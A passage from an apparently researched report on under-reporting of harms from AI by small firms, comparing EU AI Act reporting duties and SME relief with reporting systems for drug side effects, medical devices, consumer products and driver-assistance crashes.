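| A simplified form for technical documentation | Providers that are SMEs or small mid-caps | Duty unchanged, though the files may hold less detail |
| Simplified quality management | Providers that are SMEs without partner or linked companies | Duty unchanged |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Providers, particularly SMEs and small mid-caps | Duty unchanged |
| Lower maximum fines | SMEs and small mid-caps, including deployers | Duty unchanged, but silence is cheaper |
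| Priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI under supervision | SMEs and small mid-caps | None |

None of this exempts a small firm from reporting. Article 63, which allows the simplified quality management, expressly keeps Articles 72 and 73 in force for the firms that use it, as the European Commission's *Article 63* page shows. A provider's quality system has to include its procedures for reporting serious incidents, so a small supplier might simplify the paperwork for those procedures, but it would still have to report the incidents.

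Most of the relief is also for small providers, while most small firms are deployers. The Lisbon agency has the same duties under Article 26 as a larger deployer. The amendments do soften one duty for deployers of every size, who used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Parliament and Council justify this partly by the burden on smaller enterprises. But a receptionist or recruiter who knows how AI tends to fail is more likely to suspect it when something goes wrong, so less training could mean that firms attribute fewer harms to AI.

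The lower fines could have a larger effect. The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME or, now, a small mid-cap. If the Lisbon agency has a turnover of €1.5 million, its maximum fine is €45,000. At the 2% chance of discovery used earlier for the small clinic, it would pay at most €900 on average for staying silent. A national agency with a turnover of €150 million could be fined up to €15 million, which at a 20% chance of discovery is an average of up to €3 million.

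A €15 million fine would bankrupt most small firms, and like the clinic that had only €80,000, they couldn't pay it. Capping the fine is fair and probably reduces deterrence only a little. But if small firms can't face large fines, more of the incentive to report has to come from raising the chance of discovery or reducing what they lose by coming forward.

Supporters of relief have a good argument that it could produce more reports. A short form is more useful than a long one if the owner would ignore the long one. Stretesky's study of American polluters suggested that small companies often failed to report because they didn't know about the policy. The amendments also require the Commission to publish practical examples and to consider smaller firms when it writes guidelines, which could help firms that would report if they knew how.

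The opposing view is that reports depend on records, and the relief lets small suppliers keep less detailed ones. To show that a CV tool penalised disabled applicants, an investigator needs to know what data the supplier trained it on, how the supplier tested it and what the tool did with each CV. A small supplier's simplified file might leave out the test that would explain the fault. The new law also drops a planned binding template for monitoring after sale. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, so suppliers may keep records that are hard to compare.

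The simplified forms probably do little damage. They must still cover every element the Act requires, and the duty to keep logs is the same for firms of every size. The postponement and the exemption for older systems remove far more records, because they suspend the duties themselves. Both apply to all firms, but large firms still have complaint forms and compliance staff. A small agency that would save its logs only because of the Act has no reason to do so until December 2027, and perhaps not even then.

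### Rules for the largest developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable or far-reaching general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty does not cover small firms that only use AI. The Commission has published a template for these reports and makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

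OpenAI reported an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the AI Office in 2026. Unlike the Lisbon agency, OpenAI has lawyers and attracts outside scrutiny. OpenAI might not learn about applicants the agency rejected, even if an OpenAI model had ranked them.

Some American states have also begun with the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers developers of the most powerful models. Neither law requires a clinic or recruiter to report harm from the AI it uses.

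Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, did cover deployers, and it treated small ones differently. Lawmakers have since reopened the Act, but under the original version, deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk management programme and the yearly impact assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. They still had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a high-risk system had discriminated against someone. A small recruiter that met the conditions would thus have had to report discrimination without having to carry out the assessments most likely to uncover it.

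## Adverse drug reactions

The EU AI Act's reporting duties are too new to show whether small firms comply with such rules, but medicines have a much longer record. Countries began to set up national systems for reporting side effects in the early 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies. The World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme in 1968, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. Researchers have since measured how many side effects these systems miss in hospitals and small medical practices.

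An adverse drug reaction is a harmful and unintended response to a medicine. Most countries rely on spontaneous reporting, in which the regulator waits for people or firms to send in reports. The AI Incident Database similarly depends on volunteers.

### From the patient to the regulator

Suppose a patient of a small clinic starts taking a new blood pressure tablet and faints a week later. Before her doctor or pharmacist can report this, she has to mention it to them, and they have to suspect the tablet rather than the hot weather or a missed lunch. The doctor may then lower the dose and note the faint in her records without reporting it. If the doctor does decide to report it, the report can go to the regulator or to the company that sells the tablet. The patient can also report it herself.

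In Italy, a doctor who suspects an adverse drug reaction reports it to a local contact person, who has seven days to enter the report in a national network linked to EudraVigilance, the EU's database. *Pharmacovigilance workflow in Europe and Italy and pharmacovigilance terminology* explains that the authorities then decide whether the medicine caused the reaction. The doctor needs only a suspicion to report, whereas a deployer under the EU AI Act must first have identified a serious incident.

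Drug companies have stricter reporting duties than doctors. In the EU, a company licensed to sell a medicine should report a severe reaction within two weeks of learning about it and a milder one within three months, according to *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*. In the United States, the duty covers makers of brand-name and generic drugs, and the packers and distributors named on the labels, according to *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines there. American doctors and patients report voluntarily.

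This route resembles the one in the AI Act, where the deployer tells the provider and the provider reports to the authority. But a doctor who reports a reaction is usually reporting a problem with somebody else's product, which she may have prescribed correctly. If a clinic's booking assistant told a patient with chest pain to wait a week, the clinic would have to report the result of its own decision to let the assistant answer. Small firms may therefore report harm from AI even less often than doctors report harm from medicines.

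### How to measure what goes unreported

To find out what a regulator's database lacks, researchers search for the reactions themselves, for example by reading medical records or questioning patients. They then check how many of those reactions reached the regulator:

under-reporting rate = 1 − (reactions reported ÷ reactions found by intensive search)

Suppose researchers follow 5,000 patients closely and find 50 reactions, and the regulator has reports of three of them. The reporting rate is 6% and the under-reporting rate is 94%.

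Intensive searches miss cases too. If the 5,000 patients actually had 80 reactions, and the regulator knew of none of the 30 that the search missed, the true under-reporting rate would be about 96%. Statisticians can sometimes use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases are missing from both lists. Researchers have also used it for workplace injuries.

The two lists also have to cover the same reactions, which is hard to ensure. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug-induced’ disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) checked hospital statistics against reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme for 1996 to 2000. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. Where reports outnumbered hospital cases, the hospital statistics must have missed some cases or classified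 them differently. Under-reporting seemed to be less of a problem for fatal reactions, which supports using deaths to check other counts, as suggested earlier for AI incidents.

### Doctors' practices and hospitals

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), the best-known summary of such measurements, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. In a typical study, the regulator received reports of about one in 17 of the reactions that researchers found.

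One might expect serious reactions to do much better, but the results were mixed.

| Reactions studied | Number of studies | Median under-reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions in general practice | 5 | 95% |
| More serious reactions in general practice | 5 | 80% |
| More serious reactions in hospitals | 5 | 95% |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs | 19 | 85% |

The first two rows come from the same five studies. Family doctors seem to have reported about one in five of the more serious reactions, while hospitals reported about one in 20. On these figures, the smaller workplaces reported about four times as large a share, but the figures come from small groups of studies in different places, which may have defined "serious" differently.

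Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference in under-reporting between all the general practice studies and all the hospital studies. This is the closest that research on medicines comes to a comparison by size. A hospital may have hundreds of doctors, its own pharmacists and a safety committee, while a family doctor may work with two or three colleagues. If small size alone reduced reporting, this comparison should have shown some sign of it.

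I would be a mistake, however, to conclude that size doesn't matter for AI.

Family doctors and hospital doctors have similar training, answer to the same regulator and can use the same reporting form, and the drug company must report whatever either of them tells it. A shop with a chatbot has none of these arrangements. The finding may mean that size matters little when small workplaces have the same training and reporting system as large ones. That is encouraging, but few small firms using AI are in that situation.

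A comparison between practices and hospitals could also easily miss a twofold difference in reporting, because rates vary so much between studies. The middle half of the 37 studies covers reporting rates from 2% to 18%, a ninefold range. A twofold difference looks small when expressed as under-reporting, since rates of 97% and 94% mean that one group reports 3% of reactions and the other 6%.

### Why health professionals don't report

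In 1976 the British drug safety specialist Bill Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version of it to sort the results of 65 studies, most of them surveys. These are the main reasons:

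| Reason | Share of studies that mention it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy, including lack of time and forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency, or believing that drugs on sale are safe | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence, or fear of looking foolish over a suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity about whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
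| No reporting form available | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference, or thinking that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |
| Not seeing it as their responsibility | 18% | 21% |

Ignorance would probably be a bigger obstacle to reporting for small firms that use AI than for doctors. Doctors learn about side effects as students, yet many still don't know what to report. A shop owner may never have heard that anyone collects reports of harm from AI. Most uses of AI also have no official reporting form, and an owner who thinks they have no duty to report is often legally correct.

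It may also be harder to tell whether AI caused the harm. If a rash appears after a patient starts a drug and clears up when she stops, the doctor has a reasonable clue. A clinic can resend the same message to its booking assistant, but the assistant may answer differently, or the supplier may have replaced the model since. A firm that has seen one odd reply in three years may also understandably be indifferent.

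A few of the reasons for not reporting might be stronger in large firms. An employee of a national chain can assume that the compliance department will handle a report, while a doctor at a small clinic knows that nobody else will. It is hard to say whether lethargy would be worse in large firms or small ones.

García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and conclude that personal and professional characteristics have little influence on reporting. Only six of the studies cited the workplace as a factor, but the review does not compare large workplaces with small ones. About two-thirds of the studies were from Asia and Africa, and only 6% took place purely in primary care, compared with 43% in hospitals. Surveys also record only the reasons people are willing to give, and some people may say they had no time rather than admit they were afraid of being sued.

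### What has raised reporting

If ignorance is a main cause of underreporting, training should help. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies with about 62,000 participants for Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence. The table compares the number of reports with the number under usual practice. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly which effects are compatible with the data.

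| Measure | Effect on number of reports | Range | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education session with a reminder card and reporting form | 3.0 times | 1.5 to 5.9 | Low |
| Hospital discharge form with added questions on drug reactions | 2.1 times | 1.1 to 3.8 | Low |
| Payments for reporting, combined with other measures | 4.3 times after a year | 0.3 to 57 | Very low |
| Letters or emails to family doctors and nurses | 1.3 times | 0.4 to 3.9 | Very low |

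The education result comes from five randomised trials in Portugal and Spain. The sessions also seemed to increase the most useful kinds of report, with reports of unexpected reactions rising 4.7-fold and reports on new drugs 8.7-fold. But the results varied a lot between trials, and in some trials the groups had reported at different rates from the start. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so we don't know how many of the extra reports were mistaken.

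Even if reporting tripled from the typical rate of 6%, 82% of reactions would still go unreported. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the benefit of training fades and that professionals need it repeatedly. To illustrate the effect of training, Shalviri and colleagues assume that 1,000 practitioners send 80 reports a year without it and 240 with it. Each trained practitioner would then send a report about once every four years instead of once every 12, and could forget the session or lose the card in between.

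Training is also hard to deliver to many small firms. One trainer can speak to 200 doctors in a hospital lecture hall, but 200 people in four-person firms work in 50 different places. Letters would be much cheaper. The two trials of letters took place in Swedish primary care units, the setting most like a small firm, but they were too small to show whether letters increased reporting, reduced it or had no effect. So they neither support nor contradict Stretesky's suggestion that letters about self-reporting worked better on small American polluters than on large ones.

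In the studies of payments, hospitals in Spain and China offered doctors about 1% of their salary for reporting reactions. In the Chinese study, doctors were also fined twice that amount for missing one. Such a fine requires someone who can discover the missed reaction, but in a four-person clinic the only people who can check the records are the ones who wrote them.

### Drug companies of different sizes

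Drug companies are a closer match for AI providers than doctors are, because they sell the product and have a legal duty to report. No published study seems to compare how often large and small drug companies report. The nearest evidence concerns generic drugs, which several companies may sell once the original maker's patent has expired.

*Patterns in spontaneous adverse event reporting among branded and generic antiepileptic drugs* (Bohn, Kortepeter et al., 2015) examined adverse event reports sent to the FDA on five epilepsy drugs before and after generic versions arrived. The original manufacturers sent most of the reports. Generic manufacturers sent few, even when their versions made up more than 90% of prescriptions filled.

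Some generic makers are very large companies, so this may not be a matter of smaller companies hiding harm. Reports may also go to the wrong company. A doctor who has used a brand name for 20 years may contact its owner even if the pharmacy supplied a generic, and U.S. Pharmacist's *Reporting Adverse Drug Events* notes that brand manufacturers do receive and pass on some reports about generics. Bohn and colleagues read the descriptions in 2,500 reports and couldn't tell in 84% of them whether the patient had taken a brand-name or a generic product.

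To deal with this problem, *An Algorithm to Identify Generic Drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* proposes checking the manufacturer's name, the type of approval number and whether the report uses the word "generic" or "brand". If two of the three point to a generic, the report is classed as "definitely generic". A similar mix-up seems likely with AI. If a small company's booking assistant runs on an OpenAI model, a patient or journalist may blame ChatGPT, and the company may never appear in the record.

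A legal duty to report may lead large companies to file many reports without making those reports informative. The French drug bulletin Prescrire describes a set of reports, 96.5% of them from drug companies. Only 46% of the companies' reports gave the date and the patient's age and sex, compared with 81% of those that patients and health professionals sent directly.

### Pharmacies that make their own drugs

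Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, include many small businesses. American law sets their reporting duties by type, not size. "Outsourcing facilities", which register with the FDA, must report adverse events, meaning any harm that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Ordinary state-licensed pharmacies don't have to report these events to the FDA. Pew Charitable Trusts' *U.S. Illnesses and Deaths Associated With Compounded or Repackaged Medications, 2001-19* reports that only 13 of the 43 states that responded to a 2015 survey required pharmacies that compound sterile drugs to report serious events.

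The figures for semaglutide and tirzepatide, two popular weight-loss drugs, show this effect. By 31 May 2026 the FDA had received 990 reports about compounded semaglutide and more than 730 about compounded tirzepatide, and it thinks the exemption makes under-reporting likely. In January Novo Nordisk, which sells the approved version of semaglutide and is suing many compounders, estimated that up to 1.5 million Americans were still using compounded drugs of this type (Buntz, 2026, *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports involving compounded semaglutide*). That would be about one report for every 900 users, even though these drugs often cause nausea.

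This case doesn't isolate the effect of size. Some compounders are large, such as Empower Pharmacy in Houston, which had $377 million in revenue in 2024. Most mild nausea from approved drugs also goes unreported. The case does show what can happen when the law doesn't require part of a market to report. Pharmacy trade groups are opposing a bill in Congress that would add reporting requirements.

Disasters still come to light, such as the fungal meningitis outbreak in which contaminated injections from a single compounding pharmacy caused 76 deaths and 778 illnesses (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2018). Pew's list of known compounding errors from 2001 to 2019 includes at least 116 deaths, so that outbreak would account for about two-thirds of them. Smaller clusters, or single deaths that seem to result from the patient's original illness, are much easier to miss.

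Sometimes a company between the doctor and the manufacturer holds reports that don't reach the regulator. BioTE Medical marketed compounded hormone pellets to doctors and hospitals and ran an online portal where customers could record adverse events. In 2019 an FDA inspection of an outsourcing facility uncovered 4,202 events that had never been reported to the agency (Brennan, *FDA Investigates Thousands of Adverse Events Linked to Compounded Hormone Drugs*, 2019). The FDA said BioTE had not told the companies that made the pellets either (Bloomberg Law, *Drug Marketer BioTE Didn't Report 4,202 Adverse Events*, 2019). BioTE itself was not registered as an outsourcing facility.

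In this case, doctors had reported the reactions and someone had collected their reports in one place. The supplier of an AI assistant could similarly have thousands of complaints from small clinics in its customer support system and no duty to show them to anyone. If the supplier didn't pass them on, the under-reporting would have little to do with the clinics.

### How regulators find a pattern in so few reports

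Regulators can detect some dangers even though they hear about only a small fraction of reactions, because reports from thousands of doctors name the same drug. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 200 patients, each with a different doctor. If doctors report 6% of these cases, the regulator receives 12 reports. Each doctor has seen one case and may think it a coincidence, but the regulator can compare all 12 with its other reports:

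| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | 12 | 388 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 |

A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which compares the two rows:

(12 ÷ 388) ÷ (5,000 ÷ 995,000) ≈ 6.2

Liver failure's share of reports is about six times as high for this drug as for other drugs, so the regulator has a reason to investigate. The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people took the drug, which the FDA's database doesn't reliably contain. A low reporting rate also doesn't necessarily change the ratio. If doctors had reported only half as many of the drug's reactions of every kind, the first row would be 6 and 194, and the ratio would be the same.

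But the ratio can mislead if people report one reaction more readily than others. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System*, notes that media attention and lawsuits can have this effect. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof that the drug is dangerous. And if reporting falls so low that the regulator receives only one case of liver failure, it has too little data to calculate a useful ratio.

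Pooling works only if reports use the same name for a drug, and often they don't. The FDA's public dashboard, which opened in March 2026, held 32.8 million reports. When Lakhan ranked products by number of reports, differences in spelling, punctuation and brand names could split one ingredient into several entries. *Analysis of postmarketing safety data for proton-pump inhibitors* pooled more than 10 million FDA reports to study heartburn drugs. Researchers first built a dictionary that translated brand names from around the world into generic ones. The pooled reports suggested an increased tendency towards kidney injury.

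The opposite problem occurs when one name covers several products. *Barriers towards effective pharmacovigilance systems of biosimilars in rheumatology* reports that pharmacies in Mexico dispensed four versions of filgrastim, a biological medicine, under the same code, so researchers could not tell which version a patient had received. If one manufacturer's version had been faulty, reports about it would have been mixed up with reports about the other three. To prevent such confusion, the FDA adds a four-letter suffix to the names of biological medicines. Batch numbers can narrow the search further, but medical staff often fail to record them, according to *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies*.

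### A common name for AI systems

Pooling reports could help small deployers most, because each has so few cases of its own. In the earlier example, 4,000 small firms shared an AI assistant that harmed about 1,200 people a year. If only 2% of those harms were reported, a regulator would still receive 24 reports a year. Somebody would probably notice the pattern if every report named the product, but if each named only the clinic or shop where the harm happened, they would look like 24 unrelated mistakes.

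The nearest equivalent of a drug's active substance is probably the underlying AI model, with the supplier's product as the brand and the software version as the batch. The comparison is imperfect because a drug's active substance stays the same for decades, while a supplier can replace the model behind its assistant overnight. Two products built on the same model may also behave very differently because their suppliers gave them different instructions or data. A useful report would need to name the model, the product and the version, because pooling reports by model alone could hide a fault in one product, and pooling them by product alone could hide a fault that many products share.

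A small clinic can usually find the product's name on an invoice, but it may not know which model the product uses. Even the AI Incident Database's editors often don't know who developed a system. A more realistic approach would be to ask the clinic for the product's name and the date and time of the conversation, and require the supplier to add the model and version from its records. This would not work if a receptionist had used a free chatbot through a personal account, unless the receptionist still had the chat and was willing to share it.

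## Medical devices, consumer products and cars

A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient has much the same options for reporting it in a small practice as in a hospital. For medical devices, such as glucose monitors or software that reads scans, American law requires hospitals, but not doctors' offices, to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

### Who has to report a faulty device

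Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) contains the reporting rules for manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities". The last term covers hospitals, surgical centres, nursing homes and outpatient facilities but not physicians' offices, according to the definition reproduced by LegalFix.

| Who | What they must report | To whom | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
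| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Physician's office | Nothing | – | – |

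The exemption for physicians' offices still appears to be in force. CustomsMobile's *Medical Device Reporting*, a copy of the rules checked in December 2025, still lists separate duties for user facilities. The exemption is also in the statute behind the regulation, so the FDA could not remove it without Congress.

Suppose software that reads heart traces finds nothing wrong with a patient, who has a heart attack the next day and survives. If this happens in a hospital, and the staff think the software may have contributed, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. A doctor in a four-person clinic is exempt from this rule and can decide for herself. If she does tell the manufacturer, it has to report the injury to the FDA, just as if a hospital had called. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's device database (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event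 reports were late or missing data*). Small practices can therefore still report harms through the main route, but they don't have to.

The exemption depends on the type of workplace, which only roughly matches its size. Under the regulation, a group practice with 200 doctors can be an exempt physician's office, and a national chain of clinics might be exempt too. A five-person ambulance company, however, can be a user facility with a duty to report. Still, no large hospital is exempt and most small practices are, so small workplaces generally have fewer reporting duties.

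It is unclear how many reports are lost because of this. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across harm involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported any. This suggests that most professionals who see such harm never report it. The results varied greatly between surveys, though, and the pooled figures don't separate hospitals from doctors' offices.

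These rules would probably not cover the booking assistant from the earlier example, because American law excludes software for managing appointments from the definition of a medical device. So a hospital that used it would have no more duty to report the heart attack than the clinic.

### Reports about AI devices

The FDA keeps device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 devices that use AI with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports were about two products, one that identifies microbes from patients' samples and one that measures blood sugar through a phone app.

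Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but their table puts only 63% in the two largest product categories and 82% in the four largest. Either way, a few products account for most of the reports the FDA receives about AI devices. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are the worst, since nobody knows how often people use each device, and their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

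Later work found that most AI devices have no reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. They found reports in MAUDE for 52 devices (6%), while 826 devices appeared in neither source. An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for 5.2% of devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI.

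Recalls suggest that a lack of reports does not always mean an AI device is safe. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 were among the 826 with no report or notice. Ren and colleagues searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed reports that used a different name.

Even when a report exists, it often doesn't show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on devices that use AI. The AI may have contributed to the problem in 25% of them, and another 35% had too little information to tell. In one case described by Babic and colleagues, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a hospital patient who later had serious chest pain. The manufacturer reported an injury, and the case would have looked like an AI failure if the company hadn't investigated and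 found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake.

Babic and colleagues also point out that many AI faults can't be detected from a single patient's result. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients that score and only 30 are ill, something is wrong. A hospital might collect 100 results in a month, while a small clinic might need years. A clinic that wanted to report the fault would also have no single event to put on the form.

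MAUDE also cannot show whether small clinics report less, because the field for where the event happened was empty or uninformative in all 943 reports. Of these reports, 73% lacked information on whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

There is a little evidence on the size of manufacturers. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that recalls of AI devices mainly involved publicly traded companies, according to TechTarget. The researchers suggest investors may press these companies to launch products too quickly, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But public companies may also have more recalls because they have more devices in use and more staff to investigate complaints. A small private manufacturer with few customers could sell an equally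 faulty device and never receive enough complaints to recall it.

### Late reports from large manufacturers

Large manufacturers do not always follow the rules either. A study in the BMJ examined 4.4 million reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit and 13.5% arrived late. Two-thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, and the late reports included 1,004 deaths. The remaining 15.5% of all reports had missing or impossible dates, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

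Schneider reports that three companies sent 54.8% of the late reports, with Becton Dickinson accounting for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%. The first two are among the world's largest device companies, so having a compliance department doesn't guarantee timely reports.

Large manufacturers send far more reports, so they would have many late ones even with a good record. The average manufacturer was late with 23.4% of its reports, according to Medical Device Network, while 13.5% of all reports were late. The first figure can be higher only if manufacturers with few reports tend to be late more often, as a small invented example shows.

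| | Reports | Late reports | Late rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large manufacturer | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Nine small manufacturers, 10 reports each | 90 | 27 | 30% |
| All ten together | 1,090 | 127 | 11.7% |

The large manufacturer sent 79% of the late reports although it had the lowest late rate, and the ten manufacturers' late rates average 28%. The BMJ figures follow the same pattern. Leaving out the reports without usable dates raises the overall late rate to 16% but doesn't change the pattern. However, a manufacturer with few reports may be a large company that sells few devices.

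A late report is also better than none. A company that searches its old service records and reports the cases it missed will look less punctual than one that never checks. But a company can benefit from delay. For one glucose monitor, all the late reports arrived in the month the company announced a recall, when keeping quiet no longer benefited it much.

### The duty to report dangerous products

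American law on consumer products makes no exception for small firms. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to every manufacturer, importer, distributor and retailer. A firm must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it has information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

- the product breaks a safety rule
- it has a defect that could create a substantial hazard
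- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death

"Immediately" means within 24 hours. A firm that is unsure may first investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. The Commission also treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable firm would have known, so leaving complaints unread is no defence. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a deployer's duty to report a serious incident starts only once it has identified one. However, deployers must also give notice if they have reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk.

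Suppose an online shop with three staff imports 2,000 heaters that use AI to decide when to switch on. A customer writes that one came on while she was out and scorched a curtain. The owner could easily treat this as an ordinary complaint and just refund her. But the shop still has the same legal duty to report as a national retailer that has had 100 such complaints and can see a pattern.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many small importers and online sellers comply. The Commission regularly warns the public about products whose sellers, often based abroad, didn't respond or refused to carry out a recall. These warnings show that some small sellers ignore the Commission, but they cover only products it already knew about. When a seller closes one online shop and opens another under a new name, there may be nobody left to hold responsible for products sold through the first.

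Large companies break this law too. The exercise company Peloton agreed in 2023 to pay about $19 million, mainly for failing to report promptly that its treadmill could pull people underneath. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child. The same year, a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA, a California distributor, of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They were the first people convicted of a crime for breaking the reporting duty. Like the AI Act, the American law makes a company's size a factor in civil penalties, and it directs the Commission to avoid undue harm to small businesses.

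Some of the duty to report may move from small sellers to the platforms they use. In 2024 the Commission ruled that Amazon was a distributor of the goods it stored and shipped for other companies selling on its site. Amazon has challenged the ruling in court. If such platforms count as distributors, they would share the duty to report, and they can see returns and complaints from thousands of small sellers. A platform could notice, for example, that heaters sold by 40 sellers under 40 brand names all came from the same factory.

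Section 15(b) would rarely apply to the small firms in the earlier examples, because a clinic's booking service and a recruiter's decision are probably not consumer products, even if AI is involved. The law also generally keeps a company's report confidential until there is a recall or similar action, so a reported incident might still never reach a journalist or an AI incident database.

### Counting injuries at the hospital

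The Commission has another source that does not depend on firms. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects information on injuries from about 100 American hospitals. It works as follows:

1. The Commission sorts hospitals that have a 24-hour emergency department by size, with children's hospitals in a separate group, and draws a random sample from each group.
2. Somebody hurt by a product goes to an emergency department, usually one nearby.
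3. If the hospital is in the sample, a trained coder reads the patient's record and enters the age, the injury, the type of product and a short description.
4. The Commission gives each case a weight, so that a case from a group where it sampled one hospital in 50 counts as about 50 cases nationally.

The firm that sold the product isn't involved in any of these steps. It may not know the injury happened, and it can't influence which hospitals are in the sample.

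Suppose heaters from one large manufacturer burn 2,000 people in a year, and heaters from 1,000 small sellers burn another 2,000, two for each seller. If the sample covers one emergency visit in 50, each burn has a 2% chance of being recorded, whoever sold the heater. The expected number of records is then the same for both groups:

2,000 × 0.02 = 40 records

40 × 50 = an estimate of 2,000 injuries

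The number of records would vary by chance, typically by about six, so the estimate would usually be within a few hundred of the truth. The real error would be larger, because injuries cluster around particular hospitals, but it wouldn't favour either group. If the count had depended on firms' own reports, it might have missed almost all of the small sellers' half of the 4,000 burns.

The sample is much worse at identifying who is responsible. A seller with two injured customers has about a 4% chance of appearing in it. The codes identify types of product, such as heaters, not brands, so an investigator could identify the brand only if the description mentioned it. The system also misses people who treat a burn at home or see a family doctor. It is too small for rare harms, since the Commission treats an estimate based on fewer than 20 records as unreliable.

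NEISS data would also usually not show that AI was the cause. The coder knows only what is in the patient's record, which usually comes from the patient. If a heater's AI switched it on at the wrong time, the record will probably read "burned by heater". If someone followed a chatbot's advice and mixed two cleaning products, it may read "inhaled fumes from bleach". A researcher could search the descriptions for words like "chatbot", but would find only the cases where a patient mentioned the AI and a nurse wrote it down.

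The heart attack after the booking assistant's bad advice wouldn't count, because NEISS covers injuries from products and a heart attack is an illness. An unfair rejection by a recruiter or a missed eviction deadline doesn't bring anyone to an emergency department. Random sampling can therefore make up for firms not reporting harms, but only when the harm sends people to a hospital and somebody there asks about AI.

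### Crashes with driver assistance

Cars are one of the few areas where American companies must report harm specifically because automation was in use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, first ordered this in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs for three years from April 2025.

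The order separates driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human stays responsible, from automated driving, where the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a driver-assistance crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before the crash and at least one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
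- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag inflated

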